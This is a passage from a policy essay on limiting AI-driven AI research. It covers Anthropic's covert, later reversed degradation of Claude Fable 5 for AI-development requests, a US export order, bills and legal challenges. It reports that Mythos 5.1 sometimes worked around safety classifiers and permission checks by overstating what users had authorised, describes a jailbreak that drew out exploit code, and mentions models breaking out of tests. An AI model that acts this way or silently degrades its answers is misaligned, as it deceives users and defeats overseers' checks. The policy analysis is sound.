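The answer soon became less clear. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. But according to Brinsa, a confidential version of the report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

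On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published its view that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two judgments are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

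Including expected progress lets a developer act before the acceleration arrives, but outsiders can hardly check what the developer expects. Even current effects are difficult to measure. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

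The definition also does not distinguish between individual projects. The student has no measurable effect on the pace of AI progress. The safety team and the pretraining agents might work for the same company, which would cross the threshold as a whole, so the definition would not separate them. Measuring the effect could help decide when stricter rules should start, but the rules would still need another definition of the work they cover.

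#### Type of task

The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, screen for particular kinds of work, such as, according to Anthropic, building pretraining pipelines, designing AI chips, and building the infrastructure that spreads training across many computers. This resembles the Bucy report's focus on keystone equipment, since it targets a few steps that developers of large models cannot do without.

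The laboratory's project clearly falls within this definition. The safety team's project mostly does not, although it could if the team needed to change the training system for an experiment. The student is harder to protect than the table suggests, because code that trains a small model can look much like code that trains a large one. Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it also says it put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner.

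People can also divide a restricted task into harmless-looking parts. An engineer might ask for help with a slow piece of numerical code without mentioning pretraining. A ban on all such requests would block a lot of ordinary programming.

The definition does not specify who is doing the work. Anthropic's stated concern is "accelerating other AI developers", so its own agents are not the target. A law could apply the same list of tasks to every developer.

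#### Degree of autonomy

Other proposals focus on how much of the work people still do. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, Jackson aims to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

A Chinese commentary sets out specific levels. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI starts building itself", criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for focusing on how capable and dangerous a model is. It proposes to regulate the steps of the loop instead:

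| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Run in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limit resources and permissions; require outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audits |
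| 5 | Completes the whole loop of self-improvement | No unsupervised development; strictest security and joint international assessment |

Four "gates" would support these levels by limiting what an AI system can change, restricting its access to key resources, stopping it from judging its own changes, and requiring human approval before any major change goes into use.

The student's project is at level 1. The safety team is harder to place. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, described earlier, people set the goal and the scoring rules, which suggests level 2, but the agents came up with their own ideas, which suggests level 3. At level 3, the team would need outside tests. The laboratory's agents would be at level 3 or 4, depending on how much of the work people still did.

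A laboratory could lower its level by having someone approve each step. The approval is a real safeguard if this person has time to understand the changes, but when the agents make hundreds of changes a day, it may be little more than a signature, like the end-use statements that the Bucy report warned against relying on.

Autonomy is a good measure for people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. It is less useful for those who worry about speed or the concentration of power, because a company whose engineers direct thousands of agents could make very fast progress without reaching the top level of autonomy.

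#### Research field

Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty would restrict certain fields of research. Scher and colleagues include it because better algorithms could keep making AI more capable even if nobody trained a larger model. It would cover research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions would apply to research by people as well as by AI systems, so they are much broader than a limit on the use of AI.

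The laboratory would have to stop redesigning its pretraining, whether its agents or its engineers did the work. The student could train the small model without approval, but a thesis on more efficient ways to train models might be prohibited, however small the experiments. The safety team could probably study supervision until it found a method that also made models more capable.

Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but they also expect that the list of restricted fields may have to grow. It could then run into the same problem as the Militarily Critical Technologies List. Almost any advance in computing might contribute to more powerful AI, just as almost any advance in manufacturing might contribute to a weapon. Officials would also have to judge where a project might lead before anyone knew its results. The draft treaty would use interviews and whistleblowers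 to help find violations, but these can't settle which research counts as a violation.

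## Restricting use through the developer: the Claude Fable 5 case

A developer can restrict the use of its own model without waiting for a law. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, to stop other companies from using it to build their own large AI models. At first Anthropic planned to hide the restriction from the people it affected. Within two days it gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction.

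### A restriction that users could not see

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both, lists the subjects that trigger Fable 5's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and the development of the most advanced AI models.

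For most of these subjects, Anthropic sent a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Requests about AI development got different treatment. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well, and the user would get no notice. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original wording, which names three possible methods:

- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives
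- steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity during an answer to push it in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company also said it expected almost no change in the model's behaviour, except that it would be worse at developing large language models.

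Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Its underlying worry was that Claude could help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic said it was still unsure how severe this risk was.

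Early prototypes for deliberately weakening Mythos 5 made the model fail repeatedly at its own reasoning, and Anthropic observed what it called apparent distress in the model. Anthropic reported no increase in such signs with the version it launched.

### Criticism and reversal

The restriction took up one paragraph of a 319-page document, but readers found it within hours. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, believed Anthropic had never announced such an intervention before. He objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

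Goldman (2026) collected reactions from across the field in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open-weight models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would hold back people who develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

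The critics accepted some safeguards. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. Users were notified when those filters were triggered. By contrast, Lambert considered the AI development safeguard damaging.

On 10 June Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said, and apologised. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, according to its changelog. A flagged request in Claude's own apps now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set it to switch to another model automatically. The revised card no longer includes the estimates of 0.03%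 of traffic and 0.1% of organisations.

Secrecy makes the restriction harder to evade. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, while someone who receives a mediocre answer may not realise they have been restricted. But honest users can't tell either, so an engineer whose training code performs badly might spend days looking for a mistake that the model introduced, and anyone flagged in error won't know to complain. Even users who are never restricted can't rule it out when they get a poor answer.

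The hidden version also conflicted with Anthropic's safety work. The same system card considers the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other large AI developers. If a developer secretly makes a model give worse help, outsiders will find it harder to recognise a model that does so because it is misaligned.

### What the visible version withholds

A flagged engineer who gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 keeps a capable assistant for routine work and loses the most on difficult problems. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses software problems from real projects, Anthropic reports 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, Fable 5 scores 29.3 and Opus 4.8 scores 13.4.

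The fallback also improves over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, shows that the restriction was still in place. In tests of the complete system, Anthropic sent flagged requests about AI research and biology to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. The restriction resembles CoCom's practice of releasing older machine tools while holding back the newest, because customers stay behind the latest technology but are not held at the level of June 2026.

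It is less clear whether the restriction continued in Fable 5.2. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as differing mainly in those fields. But a restriction that applied equally to both would not show up as a difference between them.

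In the September tests, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour when a conversation fell back to a less well-behaved model. The company considered this a minor problem, partly because the fallback model was also less able to help with anything harmful.

Agents create a further difficulty because they may get round a block themselves. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The model seemed to be trying to finish its task. An agent blocked halfway through a long programming job could do the same, even if its user never intended to break the rules.

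### Why precision is hard

Restricted work is rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag other things. Suppose that 3 requests in every 10,000 are restricted work. A classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

- 300 are restricted, and the classifier catches 297 of them
- 999,700 are ordinary, and the classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

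Only about 23% of the flags (297 of roughly 1,297) are correct. Under Anthropic's original plan, a model using a classifier like this would have secretly given worse answers to more than three ordinary requests for every restricted one.

Catching fewer violations would not help much. If the classifier caught only 80% of them, about 19% of its flags would be right. The error rate on ordinary requests matters far more:

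| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 3% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 23% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 75% |
| 0.003% | about 30 | 91% |

This example is invented, and it uses the 0.03% figure differently than Anthropic did. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect 0.03% of all traffic, including requests flagged by mistake. The example assumes that 0.03% of traffic is actually restricted work, so the total flagged rises to about 0.13% once mistaken flags are added. To stay within Anthropic's estimate, a classifier would have to mistakenly flag fewer than 3 in 10,000 ordinary requests. Even then, most of its flags could be wrong if restricted work made up less than 0.03% of traffic.

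Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each ordinary request has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, a session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one. For an agent that makes 500 requests, the chance is 39%. Real errors would be less evenly spread, because they would concentrate in projects that look suspicious throughout. Most users would be spared, but a few would find the model close to useless.

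Anthropic had similar trouble with its other filters. At launch it reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback of any kind, but Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined the company, still called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still blocked sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If every block it removed was a mistake, at most about 15% of the original blocks were correct. The true share may have been higher, since Anthropic could also have decided to allow some work that it had meant to block.

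One remedy is to look at who is asking as well as what they ask. Suppose all the restricted requests in the example come from a few AI companies that account for 1% of traffic. If the classifier screens only those companies, it wrongly flags about 10 requests per million instead of 1,000, and 97% of its flags are right. Anthropic estimated that fewer than 0.1% of organisations would be affected, which suggests that restricted work may be this concentrated.

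However, this approach only works if the developer knows its customers. A company that expects screening can open an account under another name or buy access through a reseller. The developer must either screen everyone and wrongly flag many customers, or screen only known AI companies and miss those willing to lie, which are the ones Anthropic said it most wanted to stop.

### The developer's exemption for itself

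Anthropic made the restriction visible, but this did not address the complaint that it had exempted itself. The most direct objection came from Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, who said that Anthropic had the leading model and let its own staff use it for research on the next one, while hindering everyone else who tried. Howard argued that the most advanced AI would therefore keep improving and that power would become more concentrated.

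The June system card refers to "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before its release. In one example, staff used the model to study a new way of steering a model, and in another it strengthened a set of tests for AI agents after a single prompt. Some of this work is safety research, but it still shows that Anthropic's researchers had the model's help before any customer did.

Mowshowitz defends Anthropic's right to refuse, arguing that the company has legitimate reasons not to want others to build advanced models with Fable or Mythos, even if some of those reasons are commercial. In his view, the serious mistake was the secrecy, which Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. This is a reasonable defence of a business decision, since few companies would help competitors copy their main product, but it does not show that the restriction makes anyone safer.

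Anthropic's argument relies on its claim that rivals may have weaker safeguards. But the classifiers restrict use according to the task, so they treat a cautious laboratory and a reckless one alike. The argument would be sound if the restriction depended on how careful a rival was. A policy that followed this reasoning more closely would give access to developers who could show that their safeguards were as good as Anthropic's.

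Anthropic's safeguards have had failures too. In September the company raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned behaviour by its models will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It said incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The risk may still be lower than at other companies, but Anthropic has a financial interest in that conclusion. Customers it turns away therefore have good reason to want an outside judgment.

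The restriction probably hinders most the developers who are least able to speed up the most advanced AI. A large competitor with a strong model can use that model for its own research and loses little when Fable 5 refuses to help, but a university group or a small company may have nothing comparable. The restriction could matter more if Anthropic's models moved far ahead of everyone else's, because even large competitors would then want to use them.

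### Proposals to limit or share the leader's own use

In a thread reproduced by Willison (2026), Howard proposed reversing the restriction, so that the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on the most advanced AI, while everyone else would get access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", Howard wrote. The arrangement would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power.

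Howard's proposal was a challenge to Anthropic, on the grounds that a company that has the best model and wants AI progress to slow should start by restricting itself. He was not campaigning for a slowdown himself, and wrote in the same thread that recursive self-improvement should be opened up to as many people as possible.

The proposal would reduce the imbalance, but it would not stop the frontier from advancing. The leading laboratory would still have its researchers, chips and older models, and its competitors would use the best model to catch up with the leader and then overtake it.

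An invented example shows the likely effect. Two laboratories each make one month of research progress per month without the top model and 1.4 months with it, and the leader is six months ahead. Under Howard's rule, the leader moves at a pace of 1 and the follower at 1.4, so the follower catches up in 15 months. By then the frontier has advanced by 15 months of progress, compared with 21 if the leader had used its own model. After that, the two keep trading the lead. Each spends about half its time under the restriction, and the frontier moves at an average pace of 1.2.

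In this example, the rule slows the frontier by 29% at first and by 14% once the follower has caught up. The slowdown is real but limited, and it depends on the leader obeying the rule, which it could avoid by keeping its best model off the public rankings. A leader that obeyed would also give up its position to competitors who had made no promise to be careful, which is Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone.

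Another possibility is to let the leader keep using its best model but require laboratories to give researchers at rival companies access to their internal models at the same time as their own staff. In the example, both laboratories would then move at a pace of 1.4. The leader would stay six months ahead, and the frontier would advance as fast as if there were no limit.

Sharing would thus address the concentration of power but not speed. It would also let outsiders learn about a powerful model when the developer began to use it, not months later. But it would give rivals more opportunity to copy the model through distillation, and it would make the model available to the developers whose safeguards Anthropic distrusts.

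Vetting could reduce both risks. Anthropic already runs verification programmes that let life sciences and cybersecurity organisations apply for less restricted versions of its models. A similar programme for AI research could admit universities, safety groups and even competitors that accept security checks and keep records of what they do. It would work much like export licensing, except that the company deciding on applications would often be competing with the applicants.

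## Restricting use by law: export orders, licences and proposed bans

A law can bind a developer that exempts itself from its own restrictions. But few existing laws cover the use of an AI model, so in June 2026 the US government used one written for exports. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order arose from a cybersecurity concern and was unrelated to AI research, but it is the clearest example so far of a government restricting the use of a model at short notice.

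### The order of 12 June 2026

The order was an "is informed" letter. US export rules normally list controlled items in advance, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

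News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included deemed exports. Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, other than a permanent resident, is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Paris.

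Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security
- a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

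The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to the citizens of every foreign country, including US allies. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions other suspected causes, none of which involves AI research. One is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

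The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. It had also trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials early access to models with new capabilities relevant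 to national security, and computing power to test them. Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick warned the controls could return if Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce's legal theory was new. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a deemed export requires someone to release technology or source code. A person who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

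Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that a skilled programmer can also partly reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory that a model's answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item. This theory would cover little AI research. Help with designing an advanced chip might qualify, because those chips are already under export control. Help with pretraining probably would not, because in May 2025 BIS rescinded the Biden administration rule that had extended controls to model weights.

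On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### Speed without review

The order took effect within hours, while CoCom's members reviewed their lists only every three or four years. Speed matters if a model is dangerous, but Commerce moved this quickly by skipping steps that might have caught a mistake. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. For an ordinary licence application, the State, Defense and Energy departments all have a say.

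Four members of Congress from both parties had raised this in June. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence it had, what would persuade it to lift the order, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

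Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had a stake in the answer because it wanted its model back, but CoCom's reviewers also had to weigh availability elsewhere, among other factors.

The order was also imprecise, because it restricted people by nationality, whatever they were doing. A Canadian teacher planning a lesson needed a licence, but an American trying to break into a hospital's network did not. Anthropic could see users' requests but not their nationality, so a rule restricting particular tasks would have been easier to apply quickly, even with the classifier errors described earlier.

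### What export law leaves out

Export law governs transfers to foreigners, so a US company's American staff need no licence when they use its current model to build the next one. Export controls therefore don't cover the research that most concerns supporters of use limits.

The June order applied inside Anthropic, but it restricted staff only by nationality. Until 26 June, an American engineer could legally have used Mythos 5 to redesign the company's pretraining, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa could not have used it for any task. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If it lasted, it would also make it hard for US companies to recruit foreign researchers. Losing these researchers would slow AI research, but it could also encourage automation, since a company short of skilled staff has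 more reason to give their work to its models.

### Bills in Congress

The United States would probably need a new law to restrict a company's own research. Members of Congress have proposed several relevant bills.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, the pace of capability growth and work without human oversight | Commerce Department | Discussion draft in the House |
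| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Models found to be dangerous | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Revised bill in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and all advanced AI development until rules are ready | New cabinet-level agency | Proposed, not passed |

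#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of this bill on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI progress and with recursive self-improvement.

The draft would give these powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. It could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them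 internally, so the law would apply before a developer used a new model to help build its successor.

A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce. If CAISI had allowed Anthropic to improve its models at no more than 1.5 times their earlier rate, even METR could not have been sure that the company had broken the limit. METR's central estimate for October 2026 was about 2 times that rate, but it was too uncertain to rule out a figure below 1.5. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but would not stop work on better algorithms. The oversight requirement targets automation more directly, provided that CAISI can tell whether people are really supervising the work or only signing it off.

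The bill would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, these measures would apply from the second half of 2028. With AI advancing at twice its earlier pace, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

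#### Prior approval and the limits of release rules

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Independent organisations would check the models, whereas under the SAFE AI Act the government would test them itself. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has a similar structure but sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would let the government block dangerous models.

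Requiring approval at release is poorly suited to controlling AI research, because a developer could still use an unreleased model to work on its successor without approval. The wait for approval might even encourage such use. An approval rule would help more with the problem in the June order, since it would settle who may use a model before millions of people depend on it.

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader check. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including automated research that could accelerate the other three (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). But in October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make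 a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is now.

#### A pause on advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the most restrictive law. According to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

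The pause would stop AI research automation by stopping the research, whether people or models did it. Officials would not have to decide how much automation is too much, but they would still have to define "advanced" AI. The permanent ban also depends on a definition. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the bill would cover any system that matches them across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer could argue for years about whether its newest model met this definition.

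#### Prospects

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Voluntary commitments

The White House has preferred agreements with companies. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

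Ten days later, Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The government reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what it requires of developers.

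The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, is a further set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. None of these steps itself limits the automation of AI research. The standards could eventually cover it, and auditors could make a later limit easier to enforce by reporting how much of the research the models were doing.

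### Constitutional objections

A new law would also have to withstand legal challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US judges might treat licences for AI models and secrecy rules for AI research. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, so the paper's warnings about legal obstacles come partly from a supporter of strict limits.

Mark and Scher expect that an agency could not create either system by itself. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. A lasting licence system built on Commerce's reading of export law could fail for this reason.

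The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, raises a different problem. In one of the main cases, in the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, who had written encryption software as an academic project, challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A federal court agreed that the rule restrained speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people read, from the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers discuss them, but not model weights. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

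Protection for code still allows some regulation. In 2008 a court upheld the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the argument that code is speech. But a rule that stops people from publishing research faces a much stricter test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret Defense Department study. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

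In 1979 the government had a rare success in blocking publication, when a court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. Nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas the dangers of AI research are disputed. When she announced the SAFE AI Act, Rep. Sara Jacobs cited models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those incidents strengthen the case for regulating models, but they do not show that publishing a better training method would cause irreparable harm.

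Courts accept licences more readily. Where a licence affects speech, the law must set clear standards, require prompt decisions, allow appeals to a court and make the government justify any refusal. Lutnick's June letter would be a poor model for such a law because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it did not give details of the security concern.

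Judges also ask whether a rule singles out speech by its content. If it does, the government needs a compelling reason and must restrict no more speech than necessary. Otherwise, the government needs only an important reason and a rule that reasonably fits it. Preventing future harm can count as a compelling reason. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack.

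Under these precedents, limits on use are probably easier to defend if they regulate how a company works rather than what people discuss. A law could require a person to approve each change that AI agents make to a training system without restricting what anyone publishes. A law that made developers block questions about pretraining would be harder to defend, because it would restrict conversations by subject. Anthropic's classifiers already block such questions, but the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A ban on whole fields of research, like the one in the MIRI draft treaty, would be harder still to defend, since it would restrict what people may study and publish as well as what they may ask a model to do.

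## Getting other suppliers to apply the same limit

A US law would bind only developers under US jurisdiction. American export law had the same weakness in 1949. If the US government stopped a company in Ohio from selling the Soviet Union a milling machine, a West German company could sell one instead. CoCom partly solved this problem by getting allied governments to refuse the same sales. A limit on AI research needs similar cooperation, but this time the suppliers include the United States' main rival.

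### How CoCom reached decisions

CoCom's delegates kept their discussions confidential, partly because some governments wanted to play down how far they were restricting trade with the East. A company that wanted to sell a listed machine applied to its own government, whose licensing office could approve some of the less advanced items by itself. For the rest, the government had to ask the other members for an exception, arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. Any member could block the sale by objecting.

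Changes to the lists also needed everyone's agreement, so a reluctant ally could block additions and the United States could block removals. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anybody could buy "at a thousand different places", as *The Economist* pointed out.

CoCom had no inspectors, courts or fines, so a government that wanted a sale could interpret the list of controlled goods loosely, and some occasionally ignored it. Exceptions also became routine during the détente of the 1970s. The United States asked for so many that it could hardly refuse other members' requests.

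### Why the allies disagreed

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, made up at most 10% of CoCom countries' trade. But some European and Japanese manufacturers depended on Soviet orders, and western Europe bought Soviet fuel. American manufacturers sold much less to the Soviet bloc, so strict controls cost them less.

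European governments also hoped that trade would improve relations with Moscow. They disliked Washington's habit of tightening controls to punish Soviet behaviour, as it did over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. Companies called this "light switch" diplomacy because they could not tell which contracts would still be legal a year later.

Washington first put pressure on other suppliers by threatening to cut off their aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that knowingly shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. Presidents repeatedly made exceptions to avoid weakening an ally, and the threat became less effective as Europe recovered and needed less aid.

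Re-export rules lasted longer. The United States claimed authority over American goods after they left the country, and over some foreign goods containing American parts or technology. A British manufacturer could therefore need permission from both London and Washington. Galeev and Sastry note that no other CoCom member had such rules. The United States could also close its own market, as it did in 1988, when Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products for three years. The Toshiba scandal had already led Japan to tighten its export law.

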